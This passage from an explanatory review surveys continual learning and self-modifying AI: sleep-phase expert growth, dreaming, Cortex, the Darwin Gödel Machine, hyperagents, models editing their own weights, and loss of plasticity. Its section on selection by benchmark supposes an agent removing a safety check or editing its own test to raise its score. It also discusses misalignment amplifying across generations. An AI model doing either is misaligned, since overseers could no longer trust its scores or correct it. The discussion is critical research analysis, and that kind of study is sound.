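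Suppose both continuations have ten tokens and the same meaning, and two substitutions would make them identical. The second term is then 0.8, and with γ = 0.5 the reward is 0.9. If they differed by four substitutions and the threshold were three, the reward would drop to 0.5. The training objective for the new expert combines this reward with the distillation loss.

### Where the new experts accumulate

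Behrouz and colleagues illustrate the system with three blocks that update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The middle block gains an expert every 1,000 steps. Every 5,000 steps it passes its knowledge to the slowest block and resets its own experts, so it never has more than five temporary experts. The slowest block gains an expert every 5,000 steps and has no slower block to pass its knowledge to, so it would have 200 extra experts after a million steps. With 20,000 weights each, they would add 4 million parameters.

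Accounts of the design seem to differ on whether the model's structure grows. *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes an architecture that gains new experts. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google's post describes a fixed architecture with training rules set by humans.

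Both descriptions can be correct. Behrouz and colleagues explain that resizing a network's arrays during training is difficult in practice. An engineer can instead include all the experts from the start and mask each one until a sleep phase activates it. The allocated memory then stays fixed while the part in use grows, as in Jin and Li's networks.

A masked expert does not learn while it is switched off, unlike the silent connections in Ravichandran and colleagues' network. A fixed reserve of experts also limits how long growth can continue. If the slowest block in the example had 50 experts in reserve, it would use the last one after 250,000 steps. Someone would then have to enlarge the model, or merge or remove some of its experts.

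The model's structure changes according to fixed rules that its designers set, even though the paper's subtitle refers to learning to self-modify. The designers choose how often each block updates, how large a new expert is and how it learns. The model generates much of its own training text, but it does not decide when or where to grow.

### Dreaming

After consolidation, the model enters a second stage of sleep, in which it tries to improve by training on synthetic text. Behrouz and colleagues call this dreaming, by analogy with REM sleep. It builds on SEAL, a method Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a SEAL model writes synthetic data based on new information it receives, and determines how best to learn from that data. For instance, it might write several statements that follow from a passage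 about a bridge and then train on them.

SEAL learns by trial and error which training data are useful. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on each candidate and rewards the candidates that improve the copy's performance. Behrouz and colleagues see three difficulties with using it during sleep. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so SEAL can test only a few candidates, and repeated rounds of self-improvement can cause forgetting. SEAL also draws its data only from what the model already knows, which limits new combinations of ideas.

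Their version starts with a task and some relevant context, such as a passage and a way of scoring answers about it. The model writes several dreams with the context in view. While it writes, each router adds a randomly chosen expert to those it would normally use, to reveal connections that the usual routing would miss. With a passage about rivers, for example, the model might also use an expert it normally uses for computer code.

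A filter then uses the gradient each dream would produce in training to score how much that dream could improve the model. The system keeps only the highest-scoring dreams and a few random ones for variety. If it wrote 20 dreams and kept the best four plus one at random, it would need five fine-tuning runs instead of 20.

For each remaining dream, the system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model and tests it on the task. The dream earns a reward of 1 if the copy does better than before and 0 otherwise. Like SEAL, the system then trains the model to write more text like the text that earned a reward.

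Someone has to supply the task and the measure of success that the reward for dreaming depends on, although Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as working without human supervision. An improvement earns the same reward whether it is one point or 20 points. The reward also measures only one task, so a dream can earn the full reward even if it makes the model worse at something else.

Search Engine Journal infers from the design that dreaming could change what a model has learned about a company even if nobody had published anything new about it. It also infers that an error would be easiest to correct before consolidation, since the problem of removing a single fact from a model's weights without other damage is still unsolved. The experiments tested neither possibility.

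### Results with dreaming

The main test of the complete method used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The models trained on the passages and then answered the questions without access to the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time and after a single training run on 200 passages. The last three rows each show the best version with one component removed.

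| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Without the gradient filter | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The best version beat SEAL by 2.2 points with one passage and by 3.0 points with 200 passages. The second comparison used 974 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

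Synthetic data accounts for most of the improvement over the original model. Removing dreaming lowered the score by 13.2 points with one passage and 10.0 with 200, while removing the random expert lowered it by 0.9 and 1.5. Without dreaming, the method still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.3 points with one passage and 4.2 with 200. This suggests that consolidation helps more when there is more to learn, but how much the new experts contributed is unclear because every version of the method included them.

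A second test used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The method solved 80 percent, SEAL solved 72.5 percent, and the same small model solved none when it only saw examples in its context. But the test had only eight held-out tasks, and Behrouz and colleagues had filtered out puzzles that the model could not solve under standard settings. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each task, or 40 in all, in which case the method succeeded only three more times than SEAL (32 against 29).

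### Results from consolidation alone

Other experiments tested consolidation without dreaming. One repeated the translation test from Nested Learning, with Manchu and Kalamang. An ordinary model again lost most of its improvement when it learned the two languages one after the other, while a version with three stages of consolidation kept almost all of it.

This is a good result for learning at several speeds but weak evidence for growth, because Nested Learning had already reported a similar recovery with a fixed structure. A convincing test of growth would compare two models with the same levels and the same training, only one of which gained new experts.

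The same difficulty affects a test in which models learned new categories of text in stages. Behrouz and colleagues report that a model with a sleep phase did better than the original Hope model. They attribute the gain to distillation, but the model with the sleep phase also had extra parameters, so either could be responsible.

Models did worse when their slowest block updated more often, as tested on questions about long medical records and research papers and on a search for items hidden in long texts. Adding stages of consolidation improved the results. Both findings support having a part of the model that changes rarely, though an extra stage also gives the model more training.

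### The test that isolates growth

The most direct evidence about growth comes from mathematics. Behrouz and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, with and without the new experts. They also added experts to OPSD, a method in which a model learns from its own outputs and does not otherwise grow. They tested the models on problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one year of HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

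| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Sleep without expansion | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Sleep without imitation training | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| OPSD | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| OPSD with expansion | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 |

Removing expansion lowered the three scores by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. Adding expansion to OPSD raised them by 1.3, 0.8 and 0.8. On average, expansion accounts for about a third of sleep's improvement over the original model. Imitation training, which requires no growth, made a slightly larger difference than expansion did.

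These effects are small given the size of the tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 16 attempts at each make 480 attempts, and one percentage point is about five of them. For a score near 79 percent, chance variation between attempts could produce a standard error of up to 1.9 points, before counting differences between training runs. Expansion helped in all six comparisons, which makes pure chance less likely, but the comparisons are not independent because the three scores for each version come from the same training method and model.

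Even if the gain is real, its cause is uncertain. The version with expansion has more parameters, and the experiment did not include a model that had the same number from the start. The results cannot separate the benefit of growing from the benefit of being larger. Removing expansion must also change which weights the system trains, because the full method trains only the new expert. Without that expert, the system has to train existing weights to learn anything. The gain might come from protecting the old weights, from the extra capacity, or from both.

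Behrouz and colleagues add capacity mainly to reduce forgetting over a long series of tasks, which a mathematics test does not measure. The ablation suggests that extra experts slightly improve a model's reasoning after this kind of training, but it does not show that adding capacity in every sleep phase lets a model keep learning for longer. Search Engine Journal also reported that nobody outside the team had replicated the results and that there was no figure for the computation a sleep phase requires.

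### Cortex: old weights or new channels

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a closely related system, allows a more direct comparison between changing old weights and adding new units. It starts with a model that performs better when it has some useful text in its context. The model writes questions that the text would help answer and answers them with the text in view. Cortex then trains an updated model to give the same answers without the text.

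It can store the new knowledge in two ways. The Synaptic version adds low-rank changes to existing weight matrices. The Structural version leaves those matrices unchanged and widens the network by adding channels, which are extra hidden units in the feed-forward blocks. For a block with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 hidden units, 16 new channels require about 197,000 trained weights, while rank-16 changes require about 786,000.

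Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the context's benefit the model keeps after the text is removed. If a model scores 20 percent without the text, 80 percent with it and 74 percent after the update, it has kept 54 of the 60 points the text added, or 90 percent. They separately measure how much of its original performance the model retains on unrelated questions.

After 50 successive factual updates to a model with 14 billion parameters, the Structural version kept 88.9 percent of the benefit and 99.8 percent of the original performance. AlphaEdit, a method that edits facts in existing weights, kept 22.7 and 96.0 percent. Adding units is not the only difference between the two methods, but Zhang and colleagues report that structural expansion reduced forgetting even when they turned off replay. This evidence supports growth more directly than the mathematics results do, because it comes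 from a series of updates.

Cortex also raises the question of where to add capacity. In mixture-of-experts models, Zhang and colleagues found that a shared addition, which processes every token, worked better than separate additions to each expert. A separate addition learns only from the tokens the router sends to its expert, so it may receive little training. The new experts in the sleep framework also depend on a router, so they could have the same problem.

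The sleep framework resets temporary parts as it moves knowledge to slower blocks, but Cortex has no such reset, and each structural update permanently widens the network. At 16 channels per update, 50 updates would add 800 channels to the block in the example, or about 6.5 percent.

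## The case for letting the agent choose its own changes

The sleep framework and Cortex both grow a network by rules that their designers chose in advance. These rules can make only the changes the designers thought of. If an agent fails because it gives up after one attempt, or because it has no good way to edit a long file, extra hidden units are unlikely to help. The alternative is to let the agent work out why it fails, propose a change to itself and decide whether to keep it.

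### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the strictest version of this idea because it changes itself only after a proof. Its goal is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the proof must show that the rewrite increases expected utility, the average of these values weighted by each outcome's probability. The rewrite can affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

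A simple case shows why nobody has been able to use this for a realistic agent. Suppose a new search tool would let a coding agent solve 10 more tasks in every 100 if its language model uses the tool well, but 5 fewer if the tool confuses the model. If *p* is the probability that the model uses it well, the expected change is

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5,

so the agent should add the tool if *p* is above one third. A Gödel machine would have to prove this from its axioms. But *p* depends on how billions of trained weights respond to the tool's output, and no existing theory predicts that.

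*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and concludes that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. A machine that required proof would therefore reject many useful changes. Trying the tool on a few hundred tasks would give an approximate answer.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Its agents consist of Python code around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

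1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. Use the parent's records from earlier tests to propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, starting with a small set and giving more tasks to agents that do well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

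An agent is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few children. In a simplified version of the rule, the chance is proportional to the agent's score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has four children gets 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that scores 20 percent and has none gets 0.2, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be chosen. Favoring agents with few children keeps many lineages going at once, and every agent in the archive has some chance of selection.

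Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. A run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real Python projects, took about two weeks and produced roughly one new agent every four hours. They also used Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version's best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
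| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row is the most direct test of self-improvement. In that version, agents got better at coding, but the starting agent wrote every change. It still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Letting improved agents write the changes added the other 11 and 10 points. It also made the changes more reliable, since 51.3 percent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in the third-row version.

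The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad change damaged the only agent available to make the next change. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. But the designers created the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents cannot change either. The experiment therefore supports combining the agent's own proposals with a fixed search method.

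The useful changes were mostly ones a human programmer might have made. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text; before, they had to view or replace the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one.

Such improvements can carry over to a different language model because they are in the code around the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0 percent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent, which was developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only 1.2 points on Polyglot when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

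Changing the code around a model, often called its scaffolding, is different from changing the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several other systems that change scaffolding. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by evaluating whole branches of its family tree of agents. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

Code of this kind is part of an agent's structure, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes structural changes. But its model's weights stay frozen, so these changes have no parameter learning to interact with. Zhang and colleagues imagine a version that rewrites the program used to train its model, which would change both its structure and its weights. They did not attempt it because of the computation and complexity.

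### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a routine written by the designers turns an agent's test records into an instruction for the next change. Jenny Zhang, who led that project, and her colleagues made this routine editable in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a fixed improver can only improve a system within the limits of the improver's own design. Adding a second improver would only move the problem up a level, because the second would be fixed too.

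A hyperagent avoids this by putting two parts in a single editable program. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a research paper. The meta agent can change any part of the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent receives the code, past test results and the number of rounds left.

This matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code, so one benchmark can measure both skills. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't improve an agent's editing in the same way, so if the task agent were the only part that could improve, the editing would stay as good as it was at the start.

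Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. The hyperagents did better than earlier self-improving systems at reviewing papers and designing reward functions for robots, including on tasks held back for testing. The changes they made to themselves included adding a lasting memory and a way to track their performance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics had to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is better evidence that an editable improvement procedure helps than a higher score on the original tasks would be, because that score could come from changes to the task agent alone.

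The hyperagents still could not change the language model, the tasks or the evaluation, and in the main experiments they could not change the rule for choosing parents either. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not show that improvement accelerates itself or continues without limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the more open-ended a system becomes, the harder it is to make sure that it keeps improving rather than degenerating.

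### A model that edits its own weights

An agent can also choose changes to its weights. In SEAL, the model writes training data, but gradient descent still changes the weights. In a November 2026 preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues removed gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5, an openly available 27-billion-parameter model, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights, but the software blocked gradients and training.

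In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, either to examine its internal activity or to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems. If it wanted to keep an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then made the final decision on whether to submit it.

In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. In three of those withdrawals, it had found no edit worth keeping. The table shows the other five sessions (three submissions and two withdrawals), with gains in percentage points. The 490 new problems were ones the model had never seen, and each version answered every problem eight times.

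| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted a measured pattern of activity in one late layer | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | Changed a decay rate in one layer (withdrawn) | 0.2 | – |
| 6 | Changed a decay rate in 9 layers (withdrawn) | 0.2 | – |
| 8 | Raised the same bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

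The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 were statistically significant, but the gain in session 1 was not. Results on the reserved problems were a poor guide to the size of the gain on new problems. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on the reserved problems, but one edit helped far more than the other on new ones. This may be because the software allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer on the reserved problems and 16,384 on the new ones.

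Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 61.3 percent when session 2's edit replaced session 8's.

These edits change the values of the network's weights but leave its units and connections the same. The experiment is evidence that a model can choose useful changes to itself, but it does not test whether a model could choose where to add units or connections.

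The improvement also seems narrower than it looks from the scores. The edit in session 8 probably helped the model stop before the token limit, with little effect on its mathematical reasoning. In an earlier session with the same limit of 16,384 tokens, the unedited model answered 61.7 percent of practice problems correctly and ran out of tokens on 35.2 percent, so about 95 percent of the answers it finished were correct. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. After the edit, it ran out of tokens less often.

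An earlier experiment by researchers at MIT supports the same conclusion. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, edited a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Astra stopped the small model's constant repetition, but it could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

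Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which noise had replaced eight rows of one weight matrix. The copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the faulty matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one, and limited the size of that matrix's weights, but it did the same to 19 undamaged matrices. Accuracy rose to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the faulty matrix, accuracy reached 55.0 percent, so the unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points.

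Smaller models in the same family did much worse with the same tools. The version with 2 billion parameters made no edits, and 90 percent of its attempts to run code failed. The 4-billion version changed 240 sets of weights and withdrew the changes only at the end, although every test showed that they left it unable to solve anything. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not detect a drop in accuracy.

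Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The pattern is striking, but it comes from one family of models, and each smaller version had only one session on its own weights. The Rio Times had found no independent replication as of 26 November.

### Selection by benchmark

The main objection to all these systems is that they replace Schmidhuber's proof with a benchmark score. A proof would cover everything in the utility function, whereas selection by score keeps any change that raises the score, regardless of its effects on anything the benchmark doesn't measure.

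As a result, scores on the problems used for selection tend to be too high. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes edits to its own weights. In each generation, the model writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. The software tests them on 500 hidden problems and permanently adopts the one with the largest gain, if there is any gain. The edited model then writes the next set, so the changes accumulate, unlike those in Fan and colleagues' sessions.

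The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on the hidden problems, and the fifth gained nothing, for a total of 2.50 points. On another 500 problems that played no part in selection, the gain was only 1.45 points.

Choosing the best of several candidates can produce a gap like this even if none of them helps. Suppose eight useless edits each have a true effect of zero, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, at least one edit will appear to help in 99.6 percent of cases, and the best will appear to gain about 0.7 points on average, which is as large as any of SelfWrite's gains after the first. The gap of about one point could also reflect chance differences between the two sets of problems, but the lower figure is the better estimate. Stricter statistical tests can reduce the number of useless changes a system adopts.

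The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show a similar gap. Its best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 percent of the whole benchmark. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain a difference this large, but selecting agents by their scores on those tasks would also tend to inflate the first figure.

Testing on new problems corrects an inflated score, but it does not measure qualities that the benchmark leaves out. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine developed agents using only Polyglot's Python tasks. They became slightly better at Python than agents developed on all the languages, but worse at the other languages. The researchers could see this loss only because they had tests for the other languages. An agent might also become less secure or harder to understand, and a coding score would not show it.

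Repeated selection makes this worse. If each adopted change has a 5 percent chance of damaging an unmeasured quality, the chance of at least one such change after 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmarks omit properties such as safety. They ran their agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but the agents worked only on coding tasks.

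Supporters of self-chosen change can reply that fixed rules have the same weakness. RigL adds connections that should reduce the training loss, and that loss also doesn't measure everything designers care about. But RigL can only rewire a network within a set number of connections. An agent that can rewrite any of its code has many more ways to raise its score. It could find a better editing tool, but it could also remove a safety check that slows it down, which its designers would never accept.

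Another reply is to measure more. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety and transparency to the evaluation, so that selection would favour them too. This helps only with qualities that someone has thought of and can test. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new version a model makes of itself, after tests of safety as well as performance, but their own experiments measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers.

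The evaluation has to stay outside the agent's control. An agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier, and the score would then not show whether the agent had improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such a system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

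## Whether new structure adds anything that slower weights do not

Who decides on structural changes matters only if those changes achieve something that weight changes cannot. Experiments on loss of plasticity are relevant because some remedies replace parts of the network while others change only how its weights are updated.

### How standard training wears out

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on far longer sequences of tasks than most earlier work. In their main test, Continual ImageNet, each task is to tell apart two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million pairs. The network trains on 1,200 images for 250 epochs, is tested on 200 others, and keeps its hidden weights when it starts the next pair. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy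 means the network has become worse at learning.

The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy at every step size had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden units.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to classify photographs, adding five new classes at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting was not the issue. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it lost ground after 40 classes and finished 5 percent less accurate. In a third experiment, an agent controlled a simulated ant-like robot on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. The agent walked well until the first change and then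 did worse and worse.

As the networks declined, some units died, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so training cannot revive it. The weights also grew, which makes learning slower. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1 percent, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01 percent. The remaining units also became more alike, so the networks had fewer distinct features to build on.

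### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow process to ordinary training. It keeps a running utility score for each hidden unit:

*uᵢ* ← 0.99 *uᵢ* + 0.01 |*hᵢ*| Σₖ |*wᵢₖ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the unit's output and *wᵢₖ* are its outgoing weights. A unit with a steady output of 0.7 and a single outgoing weight of 0.8 has a utility of 0.56. If its output goes to zero, its utility drops to about 0.2 after 100 updates and to 0.004 after 500.

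After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. Update each unit's utility and add one to its age.
2. Count the mature units, whose age exceeds a threshold *m*, multiply that number by a small replacement rate ρ, and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, choose the mature unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, and reset its utility and age to zero.
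4. Subtract 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights of zero leave the output unchanged, as in Jin and Li's networks, but they also give the unit a utility of zero. Without the maturity threshold, the algorithm would immediately replace it. In the 100-class experiment, ρ was 10⁻⁵ and *m* was 1,000 updates. A layer of 512 units therefore added 0.00512 to the total at each update and replaced one unit about every 200 updates.

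Continual backpropagation kept its accuracy over 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet and did better than every other method tested. On the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in ten epochs, while a fresh network took about 125. It also removed the deficit in the 100-class experiment. Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained learning needs a random component that does not come from gradients, in addition to gradient descent.

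### Is replacement a structural change?

When continual backpropagation replaces a unit in a fully connected layer, the new unit has the same connections as the old one. So, in the notation used earlier, the slow process returns the same structure *s* with different weights *w*. RigL, by contrast, changes which connections exist.

Replacing a unit could also be written as a deletion followed by an insertion, so the label is partly a matter of convention. Either way, replacement does not change the set of functions the network can represent. It only makes more of that set reachable by training. Its success is evidence that a network needs fresh units from time to time, but not that it needs more of them.

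Dohare and colleagues did not compare their method with growing networks. They designed it for systems with finite memory and pointed out that methods that keep adding units have no upper limit on the memory they use.

### Remedies that keep every unit

A simpler remedy is L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, it kept a network improving over at least 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet without replacing units or adding randomness. But on a long series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, units continued to die. With the robot, only a strong penalty prevented the decline, and it left the agent with a mediocre gait. Replacing units as well allowed a penalty ten times weaker.

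Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, changed the point towards which the penalty pulls. Their method, L2 Init, minimises

L(*w*) + λ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²,

where *w*₀ holds the random weights with which training began. The formula resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it pulls weights towards a state from which the network could learn easily, not towards what it learned on an earlier task.

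Suppose a weight started at 0.3 and training moved it to 1.3, with λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1. If the current data no longer depend on this weight, the penalty closes 0.2 percent of the remaining gap to 0.3 at each step, and after 1,000 steps the weight is back at about 0.44. If the loss still contains a term such as (*w* − 1.3)², the weight settles at 1.29. The penalty therefore mostly resets weights that are no longer useful. It can also revive dead units, because it does not depend on the gradient of the training loss.

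Kumar and colleagues tested L2 Init on five series of image-recognition tasks, and it did at least as well as continual backpropagation on four. Ordinary L2 regularisation lost much more plasticity than L2 Init on three of the five. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 100 units, but L2 Init also worked on the problems repeated with layers four times as wide.

These results count against the claim that sustained learning needs a continual supply of randomness. L2 Init draws random numbers once, before training, and then relies on gradients alone. Kumar and colleagues also tried drawing a new random target at every step, and this version did much worse, probably because the random targets average out to zero and so pull the weights roughly as ordinary L2 regularisation does, with added noise. But Kumar and colleagues did not test agents that learn from reward, for which Dohare and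 colleagues found replacement most useful.

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) studied a network that had learned 70 classes of photograph and then received 30 more. L2 Init sped up its further training, and helped it more than it helped a network starting from scratch. One objection to L2 Init is that the initial values contain no knowledge of the problem. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a variant that compares the overall distribution of weights with the initial one, so it does not penalise two weights for exchanging values, as L2 Init does.

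Normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard range, is a weaker remedy. Kumar and colleagues found that it prevented only some of the loss. In Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment, a version of it improved accuracy at first but led to a sharper fall later.

Continual backpropagation and L2 Init both restore plasticity by giving up whatever the network does not need for the current data, which may include an old skill. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their utility score is based only on current data, and Kumar and colleagues do not address forgetting. Adding a unit does not require giving up anything already learned, which is the best remaining argument for growth. Continual ImageNet cannot test this argument because old tasks rarely return.

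### The evidence from language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues indirectly tested two of these remedies in their study of language models. All their models used layer normalisation and weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, because both are standard in language-model training. The models still lost plasticity. Work by Han and colleagues, cited in the study, suggests that stronger weight decay helps but raises the pretraining loss.

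They also fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.827

*P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of tasks, each with 5 billion tokens of text. Doubling the parameters multiplies the number of tasks before the decline by about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, about three times as large as any in the experiments, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

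An agent that learned from 10 million tokens a day would take almost 500 years to reach that figure. But pretraining counts towards it too, since the decline also appeared in models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages, so a model might have lost much of its plasticity before it became an agent. Dorovatas and colleagues cite loss of plasticity as one reason to update a core model rarely. Rare updates would slow any further decline but could not undo what had already happened.

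It is uncertain whether replacing units would help these models. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95 percent of the units in one feed-forward layer became almost inactive, which is the kind of damage that continual backpropagation repairs. But in a model with 12 million parameters, plasticity kept falling after the share of inactive units had stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest replacement as a possible remedy but did not test any remedies. They mention a method that Cho and colleagues tried on models with more than a billion parameters, but only on eight tasks, which may be too few for loss of plasticity to appear.

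### What a changing mask did on its own

The experiments so far compare ways of resetting weights. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, from August 2026, comes closer to comparing a change of structure with a slow parameter. It adds seven mechanisms to a network with 1,000 hidden units and switches them on and off separately. One is the periodically refreshed mask described earlier, which keeps the 35 percent of connections with the largest weights. Another, homeostasis, leaves the structure unchanged and slowly raises a unit's activation threshold if the unit is active too often, or lowers it if the unit is active too rarely.

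In the parity task, each input is a list of 40 numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. The network has to learn that the other 37 are irrelevant. It typically memorises the 1,000 training examples long before it learns the rule, a delay known as grokking. The table shows when each version reached perfect accuracy on new examples, averaged over the runs that did so.

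| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Mask only | 43 |
| Mask and homeostasis | 22 |
| All except the mask | 53 |
| All seven | 18 |

The mask alone cut the delay by more than two thirds and did better than homeostasis alone. Homeostasis alone did better on the other task, where each input had 40,000 numbers, nearly all of them noise, and some training examples had the wrong label. The network with only homeostasis reached perfect test accuracy after about 2,570 training steps. The network with only the mask reached 90 percent but not perfect accuracy within 5,000 steps, while the plain network stayed near chance. Adding the mask to a network that already had homeostasis brought it to 90 percent sooner in all 17 comparisons but delayed perfect accuracy in 16 of them.

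The benefit on parity may have little to do with rewiring. The rule depends on only three of 40 inputs, which favours a network with few connections, and the experiment did not test a fixed sparse mask. By the study's equations, a masked weight receives no gradient from the training loss, so it can return only if an active weight shrinks below it. The mask may therefore change little once training has settled. The comparison between RigL and fixed sparse connections does separate rewiring from sparsity, but like the parity experiment, it used a single unchanging task.

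### Why a grown network can win for other reasons

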